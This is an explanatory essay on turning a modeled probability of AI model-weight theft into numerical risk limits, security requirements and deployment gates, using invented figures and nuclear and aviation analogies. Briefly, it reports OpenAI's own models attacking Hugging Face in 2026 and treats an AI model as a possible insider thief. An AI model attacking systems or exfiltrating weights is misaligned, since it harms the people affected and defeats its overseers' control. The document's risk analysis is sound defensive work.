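# From a Modeled Probability of AI Weight Theft to Security Requirements and Risk Tolerance

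## What a modeled probability of weight theft says, and what must be decided from it

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs are good. To answer a question, a computer combines the weights arithmetically with the words of the question. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and sell customers only the ability to send text to the model and get text back. Anyone who copies the file can run and alter the model without the company.

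Researchers have begun to build risk models that could estimate how likely AI weight theft is, but an estimate alone doesn't determine what a developer should do. A developer with a 21% chance of having its weights stolen this year could spend more on security, postpone its next model or carry on as before. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, what level of security and which controls that requires, and whether a model may be trained, kept or released in the meantime.

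### Why weight theft matters

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) gave three reasons to worry about weight theft: the developer loses very expensive property, the thief can remove the safety training, and nobody any longer controls who uses the model or for what. Thiergart considered the loss of property by far the least serious of the three.

Weight theft is still a large loss for the developer, which keeps its own copy of the model but is no longer the only one to have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief avoids nearly all of that. According to the research organization RAND (2024), someone who holds the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND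 priced that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

The filters and monitoring that serve as safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they no longer apply to a stolen copy of the model. The model's trained refusals, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, remain in the copy, but further training on harmful examples can remove them.

Weight theft cannot be undone. A company can fix a flaw in a model it hosts for every user at once, but it cannot fix a copy on somebody else's disk. The evidence that copies persist comes mostly from models that developers released on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites can take down the files, but motivated people still find copies. RAND also counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports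 about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known case of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. The two sources can both be right if leaks are counted separately from thefts.

Openly released models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, which limits how long the thief of a closed model stays ahead. But that short lead does little to reduce harm in the first months after a theft, and nothing to reduce harm from a model whose developer had judged it too dangerous to release at all.

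Weight theft also differs from distillation, in which a rival sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. US agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation without copying the original weights. RAND nevertheless lists it among the ways to get at a model's weights, so a probability of "theft" can be much higher or lower depending on whether the modeler counted distillation. Here theft means copying the weights themselves.

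### What "10%" can mean

Suppose a risk model gives a 10% probability of weight theft. To use that figure, readers need to know whose attempts it covers, over what period, against which defenses, and whether it assumes that someone will try.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, calls weights secure against a class of attacker if the developer has at least a 95% chance of defeating a single attempt by that class to steal them in under two months. This probability is conditional on an attempt, so the chance of theft over a year also depends on how many attempts are made. If there were six consecutive attempts, each lasting two months, a developer that only just met the standard would have a 26% chance of losing its weights within the year (1 − 0.95⁶).

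The same thing happens to 10%:

| What the 10% is the chance of | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Success of one attempt, with one attempt expected every ten years | about 1% |
| Success of one attempt, with one attempt expected every year | about 9.5% |
| Success of one attempt, with five attempts expected every year | about 39% |
| At least one theft in a year | 10% |
| At least one theft in five years, at a steady rate | about 2% |

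The top row and the worst row differ by a factor of about forty, but any row could appear in a headline as "a 10% risk of theft".

Defenses matter just as much. RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each of five classes of attacker. The experts were to assume that the target was an average technology company with only commonplace security. A method counted as successful even if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. The scores are useful for ranking dangers, but they don't measure the chance that a well-defended developer loses its weights. RAND also warns that each score covers a single operation, and that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success.

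A probability of theft depends on whose attempts it counts, and a developer can make it look small by leaving out the most dangerous attackers. Anthropic openly limits the scope of its protections in a similar way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says the company designs them against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer yet meets that higher bar. A probability of theft with the same scope would be valid, as long as nobody took it for the whole risk. Thiergart would also count the AI model itself as an attacker, a new kind of insider. A risk model that omits this possibility in effect gives it a probability of zero.

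A modeled probability also depends on how the event is defined. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters put a 7% chance on someone confirming before 2027 that the "swarm" in this incident stole any OpenAI weights. This differs from the chance that a theft happened, because a theft that nobody detects, or that nobody admits to by the deadline, counts as a "no".

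### The theft rate of an invented developer

The calculations below use a hypothetical developer of frontier models, and all its numbers are invented. Its security team considers three classes of attacker: criminal groups, ordinary operations by state intelligence services, and rare, top-priority campaigns by the most capable states. These roughly match the top three of RAND's five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity 1 to 5 (OC1 to OC5).

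For each class the team estimates an attempt rate, the expected number of serious theft attempts per year, and an attack-success probability, the chance that one attempt ends in theft given the defenses now in place. Multiplying the two gives the thefts to expect from that class in a year, and adding up the classes gives the theft rate:

theft rate = sum over classes of (attempt rate × attack-success probability)

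| Class of attacker (invented figures) | Attempt rate per year | Attack-success probability | Thefts expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| Ordinary state operations | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Top-priority state campaigns | 0.2 | 60% | 0.12 |
| All three | 5.2 | | 0.24 |

The 0.24 is an expected number of thefts, not a probability, since it could exceed 1 with enough attackers. To convert it to a probability, we can divide the year into n equal periods, each so short that it contains at most one theft. The chance of a theft in each period is 0.24/n, so the chance of no theft all year is (1 − 0.24/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−0.24), or about 0.79. The chance of at least one theft in a year is therefore 1 − exp(−0.24), or about 21%. This is slightly lower than 24% because the expected number counts a year with two thefts twice.

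In the table, criminals make about three quarters of the attempts on the invented developer but account for one twelfth of the expected thefts. Top-priority campaigns come once every five years on average and account for half. The team could report a yearly chance of theft of 2% if it left out both kinds of state attacker, or 11% if it left out only the top-priority campaigns. Its log of past incidents would consist mostly of attempts by criminals, the class that contributes least to the expected thefts.

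The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning the timing and outcome of one do not affect another. In practice, two groups may use the same unpatched flaw to get in during the same month. Such clustering need not change the expected 0.24 thefts a year. If it doesn't, the chance of at least one theft in a year is below 21%, because the same number of thefts falls in fewer years.

The calculation also assumes constant rates. This matters little within a single year. Attempts may bunch around a model's launch, but if the expected number of thefts is still 0.24, the chance of at least one is still 21%. The assumption matters more over longer periods. Over five years, the invented developer's chance of at least one theft is about 70%, but only if the rates stay the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* names three trends that suggest they won't: developers keep adding computing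 sites of uneven security, attackers gain from better models faster than defenses mature, and theft becomes more attractive as developers close off legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities. Constant rates also don't account for attackers who change their plans when they meet a stronger defense.

### How far to trust the inputs

A real developer's six inputs come mostly from the judgment of security experts, informed by records of past intrusions. Modelers then run a simulation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range, to see how widely the results vary.

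The fullest published attempt of this kind covers AI-assisted cyberattacks rather than weight theft, but it has the same structure. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine scenarios using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the resulting harm. For one scenario, nine experts estimated how much AI changes each factor, discussed their differences and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the numbers of attackers and attempts, than about the probabilities of success. Some of that difference is expected, because probabilities must fall between 0 and 1 while counts have no fixed upper limit. Still, it suggests that the attempt rate is a less certain part of the theft rate than the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against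 using their exact numbers for decisions at this time.

Past intrusions are of limited help in estimating this probability because many companies do not publish their breaches and attackers do not publish their attempts, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out. The public record is least complete for highly resourced state attacks, where the invented developer's risk is concentrated. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public, so an analyst who counted only detected operations would systematically underestimate the most advanced attackers.

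Even a well-documented case can be hard to count. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, had two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known, financially motivated criminal group took billing information and access credentials. Later that month, cybercriminals got into the company's development machines through a cloud provider and took material that included datasets. The reported losses do not include weights. The breaches could count as two attempts to steal weights, one, or none, and the attempt rate for criminal groups depends on which count is used.

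### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose the invented developer accepts its 21% as the best estimate it can get. Whether 21% is too much depends on how much risk it is willing to bear, which can be stated as an appetite, a tolerance or a limit. Risk appetite is a general statement of how much and what kind of risk an organization will take to pursue its aims. Risk tolerance is the most risk a decision maker will accept in a specific matter. A limit is a tolerance stated as a number, so that an estimate can be compared with it. For example, a river town's appetite might be to accept some flooding in order to build near the water, and its tolerance might be that its hospital may flood only very rarely. If the town then sets a maximum yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 for the hospital flooding, it has a limit, and an engineer can check whether the present flood wall meets it.

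A limit on the probability of weight theft has to be defined in the same terms as the estimate. The hypothetical developer's 21% estimate is the probability of theft over one year by any of three classes of attacker, given current defenses, and it is not conditional on an attempt. A limit of 5% per attempt cannot be compared with that estimate without knowing how often attackers are expected to try.

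The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that AI developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Instead, developers usually strengthen safeguards when a test result points to a dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues object that this leaves the risk itself unmeasured, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. The objection seems right, although their own caution about exact numbers shows why developers have been slow to set such thresholds.

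For the invented developer, getting from 21% to a course of action takes four decisions:

1. A limit: the highest theft rate, or the highest yearly chance of theft, that whoever has the authority to decide will accept.
2. A required level of security. The developer has little say over how often others try, so it must mainly bring down the attack-success probabilities, and RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) offer a scale for saying how far.
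3. A set of controls that achieves this level, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, or capping how much data can leave the data center.
4. A gate, meaning a rule that training, internal use or release may go ahead only if the developer has reached the stated level.

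## Writing the tolerance down: appetite statements and loss exceedance curves

A company that wants to limit weight theft might begin by writing, "We have a very low appetite for the theft of our model weights." Nobody could show that the company had broken this promise, because "very low" has no agreed size and no particular action follows when the risk grows. The invented developer could claim to meet it at a 2% yearly chance of theft, at its present 21%, or at 60%.

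*Re-engineering Enterprise Risk Appetite for Integrated Capacity Consumption* (Yee-Sobraques, 2025) makes the same complaint about companies that declare "zero tolerance for cyber incidents". It proposes that the company instead accept up to $50 million in combined losses from any single compromise of a critical vendor, provided that critical operations are running again within 10 business days. Anyone can test an incident against this statement, and a breach that cost $45 million but took six months to resolve would exceed the tolerance. But the statement lacks a probability, so a scenario with a $55 million loss fails whether the company expects it every year or once in a thousand years.

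### A statement that someone can break

A usable statement names an event, a measure, a period, an owner and a response. For the invented developer, it might read:

> The estimated chance that anyone obtains a working copy of our strongest model's weights without authorization must not exceed 2% in any 12 months, counting attempts by criminals and by states. The head of security is responsible for meeting this limit and reports the estimate to the board every quarter. If the estimate exceeds 2%, no further data center may receive a copy of the weights until the estimate falls to 2% or below.

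The statement covers only the theft of a working copy, so stealing a fragment too small to run doesn't count. It makes one person, identified by job title, responsible for explaining a bad quarter. The company has also chosen its response before anyone has a product launch to protect. The 2% is invented, like the other details, but it follows from the loss limits given later in this section.

The measure is an estimated chance of theft, not a count of thefts. The developer's 21% chance of theft this year leaves a 79% chance of a year without one, and about a 49% chance of three such years in a row. A board that checked only for actual thefts would probably see none this year and conclude that the risk was acceptable, even though it was ten times the board's limit.

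"Zero tolerance" works as a rule for what to do after an event. Klotz's *Creating Cyber Risk Tolerance Statements* offers security teams a sample statement that tolerates no unauthorized access to production systems and requires an incident response and a notice to executives if any occurs. As a limit on the estimated probability of theft, zero would forbid the developer to keep weights at all, since any stored file has some chance of being stolen.

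Senior managers may need a great deal of work to agree on a risk tolerance, according to *Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences*, by a working party of actuaries studying insurers. They often define risk differently, so they first have to agree on what it means. At an AI developer, one executive may be thinking of lost revenue and another of a terrorist with the stolen model.

### From appetite to risk register

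*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest official description of how an organization turns a broad statement of risk appetite into daily decisions. It divides the work among three levels. Senior leaders state the appetite. Business unit managers turn it into tolerances, which must be more specific than the appetite and stay within it. The people who run each computer system then work out what the tolerances require of that system and report back.

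Their first example is a retailer whose leaders want to minimize disruption to its websites. Under the matching tolerance, regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. Later in the same document, the tolerance is that any outage of more than four hours, for any customer, requires significant corrective action. A two-hour outage affecting 10% of customers would violate the first version but not the second. The discrepancy doesn't matter in the example, because the year's worst outages stay within both limits, but it shows how easily paraphrasing can change a limit.

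The reports go into a risk register, a table with a row for each thing that could go wrong. For each row, staff describe the threat, the weakness it would exploit and the harm that would follow. They estimate the likelihood and the impact, and usually multiply the two to get the exposure. Each row also has a longer record that lists the risk's owner, the planned response and its cost, the likelihood expected once the controls are in place, and a date for follow-up.

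Staff then compare the exposure with the tolerance. If the exposure is within the tolerance, they may accept the risk. If not, they can add controls or transfer part of the risk, for instance by buying insurance. If neither is enough, they can go back to the managers above them to reconsider the tolerance. If the risk remains unacceptable and can't be treated at reasonable cost, they must avoid it, which may mean redesigning the system. For an AI developer, this could mean not training the model, or deleting it.

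Two of these options suit weight theft badly. Insurance can repay the developer, but the thief still has the weights. Reconsidering the tolerance is sensible for a retailer, which bears much of the cost of its own outages, but riskier when most of the harm would fall on people who have no say in setting it.

Freund (2024) makes a similar point about budgets in *From Measurement to Management*. Freund, who works for a seller of cyber-risk software, observes that a company which sets a threshold but doesn't pay for the security to meet it has a second, implicit appetite. If the invented developer adopts its 2% limit and changes nothing else, its real tolerance is 21%. Freund suggests that a company review its threshold and choose a new one whenever it declines to spend more. That may do for a company gambling with its own money, but when strangers would bear the loss, a limit that rises whenever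 it becomes expensive to meet does little to restrain the risk.

In one of the NIST examples, security leaders put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 60% and the most likely loss from a successful attack at $2 million, which gives an exposure of $1.2 million. This calculation assumes that every attack succeeds. Another example, about a hospital database, avoids this by multiplying a 70% chance of being targeted by a 30% chance of success. But even a correctly calculated exposure does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones. A company that loses $1 million every year has the same exposure as one that loses $1 billion once in a thousand years, though only the second is likely to be surprised by its loss.

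### Building the curve

A loss exceedance curve shows, for each size of loss, the probability that losses over a year will reach or exceed it. Hubbard and Seiersen (2023), in *How to measure anything in cybersecurity risk*, use it to replace the risk matrix, a grid on which staff score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Actica Consulting's slides on the method, *how to measure anything in cybersecurity risk*, replace the likelihood score with an expert estimate of the event's probability within a stated period, and the impact score with a range of money that the experts are 90% sure contains the loss. The curve combines these probabilities and ranges.

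The invented developer's loss exceedance curve combines the theft rate of 0.24 a year with one new input, the size of the loss if a theft happens. Suppose its analysts count harm to everyone, not only to the company, and estimate that a theft has a 70% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, a 25% chance of $10 billion and a 5% chance of $100 billion. The $1 billion loss might represent lost business and a spate of fraud, and the $100 billion loss a major attack that the stolen model made possible.

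The first step is to add up the probabilities from the largest loss downward, because a theft that costs $100 billion has also passed the $10 billion mark. So 5% of thefts cost at least $100 billion, 30% cost at least $10 billion, and all of them cost at least $1 billion. Multiplying each share by the theft rate gives the number of thefts that costly to expect in a year. The last step turns each expected number into a yearly probability, with the same formula that turned 0.24 into 21%:

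chance of reaching a loss = 1 − exp(−theft rate × share of thefts that cost at least that much)

| Loss (invented figures) | Share of thefts costing at least this | Such thefts expected per year | Yearly chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 0.24 | 21% |
| $10 billion | 30% | 0.072 | 6.9% |
| $100 billion | 5% | 0.012 | 1.2% |

Several smaller thefts in one year could also add up to $10 billion, but at this rate the chance of ten thefts in a year is negligible.

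On a graph with loss on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, the three points form a staircase that descends to the right. Real losses come in many more sizes, so modelers usually run a simulation. For each of, say, 100,000 imaginary years, a computer draws a number of thefts and a loss for each theft. It then counts how many years reach each size of loss. With the invented figures, about 79,000 of those years would have no loss and about 1,200 would have losses of at least $100 billion.

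The average loss per theft is $8.2 billion, so the expected loss is about $2 billion a year. More than half of that comes from the 5% of thefts that cost $100 billion. In most years the developer would lose nothing, but in the worst year it would lose $100 billion, so the $2 billion figure could be mistaken for a steady annual cost if reported alone.

### Laying the tolerance over it

A tolerance curve has the same axes, but its points come from a decision maker instead of a model. An analyst can get these points by asking questions. Would the board accept a one in ten chance each year of causing a loss of $1 billion or more? If so, would it accept the same chance of a loss of $10 billion or more? If not, what chance would it accept? The answers to a few such questions form the tolerance curve, and the estimated curve has to stay below it everywhere.

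*Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation*, Mullins's software version of Hubbard and Seiersen's model, compares the tolerance with two estimated curves, one for the risk without protective measures and one for the risk that remains with them. The invented developer's curve is the second kind because its attack-success probabilities assume the current defenses. Suppose the developer's board sets yearly limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

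| Loss (invented figures) | Estimated yearly chance | Limit | Highest theft rate that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 21% | 10% | 0.105 |
| $10 billion | 6.9% | 1% | 0.034 |
| $100 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.020 |

The developer exceeds its limit at all three loss sizes. Solving the formula for the theft rate gives the last column, the highest rate each limit permits: −ln(1 − limit) divided by the share of thefts that cost at least that much. The developer has to meet all three limits, so the lowest of these rates applies. It must cut its theft rate from 0.24 a year to about 0.02, or one theft every fifty years, which gives the 2% yearly chance of any theft in the rewritten statement.

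If the board had set only the first limit, a 10% chance of any theft, the developer could have stopped reducing the theft rate at 0.105 per year. The yearly chance of a $100 billion loss would then have been about 0.5%, five times what the board says it would accept when asked about that loss directly.

The developer has to apply the limits to the whole theft rate. If its analysts divided the 0.24 into twelve scenarios of 0.02 each and checked them one at a time, every scenario would pass. Quinn and colleagues have managers combine the registers from different systems partly because risks that look tolerable one by one may be too much in total.

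Engineers drew such lines long before anyone applied them to computer security. In 1967 the British nuclear safety specialist F. R. Farmer proposed one for reactor accidents, with the size of the radioactive release on the horizontal axis and its frequency on the vertical axis. An F-N curve, common in later work on chemical plants and dams, shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

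People who use F-N curves often disagree about how steep the limit should be. The invented board's limit falls tenfold each time the loss rises tenfold, so the probability times the loss is $100 million at every point. A board that is especially averse to catastrophe would want a steeper line. If its limit fell a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in the loss, it would still accept a 10% chance of losing $1 billion but only a 0.001% chance of losing $100 billion. The developer could then allow only one theft in 5,000 years, instead of one in 50. The choice between these lines depends entirely on what the board is willing to accept, so evidence about attackers cannot settle it.

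### Where the curve misleads

Money is a poor measure of mass death. The developer must assign each death a dollar value to put it on the curve, and at an illustrative $10 million per life, 10,000 deaths sit at the same point as a $100 billion fall in the value of some companies, though few people would regard the two as interchangeable. The obvious fix is to draw a second curve for deaths, such as an F-N curve, and require the developer to meet the limits on both. The next section covers the difficulties with limits that start from deaths.

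The curve also has to end somewhere. The invented curve ends at $100 billion, which in effect gives a trillion-dollar loss a probability of zero.

A more practical problem is that the most important estimate has the weakest evidence. The 5% chance that a theft costs $100 billion determined the whole result, and nobody has a record of harm from stolen frontier models to check it against. If the analysts had said 10%, taking the extra five percentage points from the probability of a $1 billion loss, the permissible theft rate would halve to 0.01. If they had said 2%, it would rise to about 0.037, and the $10 billion limit would become the binding one. Reasonable experts could easily differ by that much. The 90% ranges in Hubbard and Seiersen's method don't help, because a 90% range normally leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes, which is where the invented developer's largest loss lies. The modeled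 losses in that 5% therefore depend on which probability distribution the modeler picks.

Quinn and colleagues sensibly recommend training experts to judge their own uncertainty and comparing past forecasts with outcomes. The comparison works well for website outages, which provide new data every few months, but a developer that meets its limit would wait about fifty years for its first theft and perhaps a thousand for its first $100 billion one. For losses in the tail, the most the developer can do is show the board several curves, one for each plausible guess, so that nobody mistakes a single curve for a measurement.

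Finally, a curve adds up losses without showing who bears them. A billion dollars lost by the developer's shareholders, who chose the risk and stood to profit from it, counts the same as a billion lost by hospitals that never dealt with the company. Much of the advice on cyber risk avoids this problem by counting only the company's own losses. Freund, for example, suggests setting a threshold as a fraction of revenue, which comes to about $5 million for a company with revenue of $4.49 billion. A developer that followed this advice strictly would leave most of the harm from a theft off its curve. The gap between private and social losses also matters when the developer chooses its controls.

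### What developers have put in writing

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they would manage severe risks. Researchers have since rated the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". One researcher first scored each part, and two others reviewed every score for consistency. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

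Setting a risk tolerance was among the areas where companies scored lowest. Four fifths of that score depended on whether the company defined a tolerance, and one fifth on how it arrived at one, for instance by consulting the public or regulators. The definition part gave equal weight to a tolerance stated in words, one with probabilities attached, and one that multiplies a numerical severity by a numerical probability.

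| Developer | Tolerance in words | With probabilities | Severity times probability | Setting a tolerance, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

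The totals are low partly because of the weighting. A company that stated its tolerance flawlessly in words but gave no numbers would have scored only about 27%. The column of zeros would be the same under any weighting, because none of the twelve companies had published the kind of tolerance that a loss exceedance curve needs.

Some companies have written down part of a risk tolerance. xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each of these gives a position on the graph's horizontal axis, the size of the loss, but none on the vertical axis, its probability. A reader therefore can't tell whether the company would accept a yearly chance of one in ten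 or one in a million.

The Emirati company G42 came close to stating a tolerance for weight theft. At one level of capability, it required that theft by a malicious individual or organization be "highly unlikely". The raters gave G42 90% for stating its security thresholds in words and 0% for stating them in numbers. "Highly unlikely" is better than "very low appetite" because it refers to an event, but the invented developer's executives could still argue over whether a 2% probability qualifies.

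The raters read only the published frameworks, so a company may have a numerical tolerance that it keeps private. One possible reason to do so is that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The frameworks have also changed since they were rated. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version that the researchers had rated. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, still urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

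*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also indicate that they consider how much risk their models add to that of competitors' models. This comparison is reasonable for estimating losses from weight theft, because stealing a model no better than one already free to download does little additional harm. It is much less reasonable for setting the tolerance. If each developer accepts whatever risk the others are already running, one careless company can raise the limit for all of them.

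## Deriving a numerical limit from the harm theft could cause

A board that doesn't want to put a price on deaths can begin with catastrophes and work backward to thefts. It decides how often it would tolerate a catastrophe that a stolen model made possible. Only some thefts would lead to one, so the board can tolerate thefts more often than catastrophes:

tolerable theft rate = tolerable rate of catastrophe ÷ probability that a theft leads to a catastrophe

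Suppose the invented developer defines a catastrophe as an attack that is aided by its stolen model and kills at least 100 people. Its board will tolerate one such attack in 10,000 years, and its analysts estimate that 1% of thefts would lead to one. The tolerable theft rate is then 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one theft a century. This is stricter than the limit of 0.02 a year from the loss curve, and the developer has to meet both, so 0.01 applies from here on.

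At the current rate of 0.24 thefts a year, the developer should expect a catastrophe about once every 400 years, which is 24 times as often as its board will tolerate.

### The chance that a theft ends in catastrophe

The analysts have no past cases from which to estimate the 1%, so they have to build it from steps. They might estimate a 20% chance that the weights reach a group that wants to kill many people, a 25% chance that such a group makes a serious attempt with the model's help, and a 20% chance that the attempt kills at least 100. Multiplying these gives 1%. Experts can argue about each step more usefully than about the 1% as a whole, but errors in the steps also multiply. If the analysts overestimate all three by a factor of two, the result is eight times too high.

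An error of ten in either direction is easy to imagine:

| Chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe (invented) | Tolerable theft rate per year | Present theft rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.4 times too high |
| 1% | 0.01 | 24 times too high |
| 10% | 0.001 | 240 times too high |

The developer fails in every row, so its board can order better security before the experts agree. It needs their answer to know when to stop, because the rows range from one theft in ten years to one in a thousand. (In the top row the 0.02 from the loss curve would be the stricter limit and would apply instead.)

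If the board considers all three rows equally likely, it should use the average of their chances rather than the middle row, because the expected number of catastrophes depends on the average. The average is dominated by the worst row and comes to 3.7%, which gives a tolerable theft rate of 0.0027. The invented analysts' 1% is meant as an average of this kind.

The 1% figure is also an average over different thieves. Suppose that 5% of thefts by criminals would lead to a catastrophe but only 0.64% of thefts by states, perhaps because a government would keep the weights to itself. With the present mix of thefts, the average is 1%. But if the developer shut out every state and criminals still stole the weights once a century, it would meet its limit on thefts while running five times the risk of catastrophe that its board tolerates. A developer that changes the mix of likely thieves therefore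 has to redo the division. The calculations in later sections use 1% throughout.

### How nuclear regulators did the same division

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals for reactors in 1986. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of prompt death from other accidents. Another limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. NRC staff took the existing risk of prompt accidental death to be about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a plant may add at most 5 in 10 million a year to that risk.

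Nobody can verify a risk that small by counting deaths, so the staff worked backward to events inside the plant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the calculation. In the worst early release of radioactivity that the staff considered, a person nearby had a 3% chance of dying promptly. Dividing 5 in 10 million by 3% gives 1.67 in 100,000, which the staff rounded down to a limit of one large early release per reactor in 100,000 years. For cancer, they divided 2 in a million by 0.4%, got 5 in 10,000, and rounded down to a limit of one case of severe core damage per reactor in 10,000 years.

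Both percentages came from a study of one plant, Surry in Virginia, and both were pessimistic. The accident used to calculate the 3% contributed only 8% of that plant's risk of early death, and the one used for the 0.4% contributed 0.2% of its cancer risk. Pessimistic inputs are a reasonable way to allow for ignorance if the people who later use the limit know about them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance objects that the same limits are poorly suited to small new reactors, since a 5-megawatt reactor holds several orders of magnitude less radioactive material than the large reactor in the staff's calculation. AI developers have the opposite problem, because a theft of next year's model may be more likely to end in catastrophe than a theft of this year's. In that case, a limit derived for this year's model would be too loose for next year's.

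The NRC also has a limit that was not derived from harm. Its 1986 statement included a guideline that a "large release" should happen no more than once per reactor in a million years, but did not define a large release. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 NRC history, describes the staff's long search for a definition that fitted the health goals. In 1993 the staff concluded that the guideline would be several orders of magnitude stricter than those goals under any definition, and the Commission let them stop looking. An AI developer that promised "no more than one theft in 10,000 years" because the number sounded safe could likewise be unable to say what harm the promise was meant to prevent.

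The NRC restricts its use of even the derived limits. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain for its numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. The NRC instead applies the core damage and early release figures when an operator wants to change a plant. A plant that exceeds them may keep running, but NRC staff expect any change its operator proposes to lower the risk or leave it the same. An AI developer above its limit could adopt the same rule immediately, for example by not sending weights to additional data centers.

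More recently the NRC has moved away from fixed figures. Under Part 53, its new rule for licensing reactors, applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*.

### Where the starting number can come from

Aviation regulators started from the accident record when setting numerical limits. In the United States, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) converts this to one failure in 114,155 years of nonstop flying by one plane.

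European guidance on certifying large aircraft derives the one-in-a-billion limit from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per ten million flight-hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each kind of failure a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Applying this limit to a whole aircraft, or to a whole AI developer, makes it a hundred times stricter than the regulators intended.

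AI developers cannot start from a record like that, because nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights. They could borrow a number that a public body has already defended. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident from a single major industrial activity that kills 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 100 or more becomes intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year. The invented board took its number from this calculation.

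The same line puts the limit for an attack that kills 10,000 people at one in a million a year, so the developer has to repeat the division for larger attacks. Its analysts think at most 1 theft in 10,000 would lead to an attack that deadly, which again gives a tolerable theft rate of 0.01 a year. If their estimate were 1 in 1,000, the tolerable theft rate would be 0.001.

| Field | Event | Limit |
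|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Prompt death of a person living near a plant | 1 in 2 million a year |
| US nuclear power | Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 a year per reactor |
| US nuclear power | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor |
| Aviation | One kind of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British industry | Accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year per activity |
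| Invented developer | Attack with the stolen model that kills 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year |

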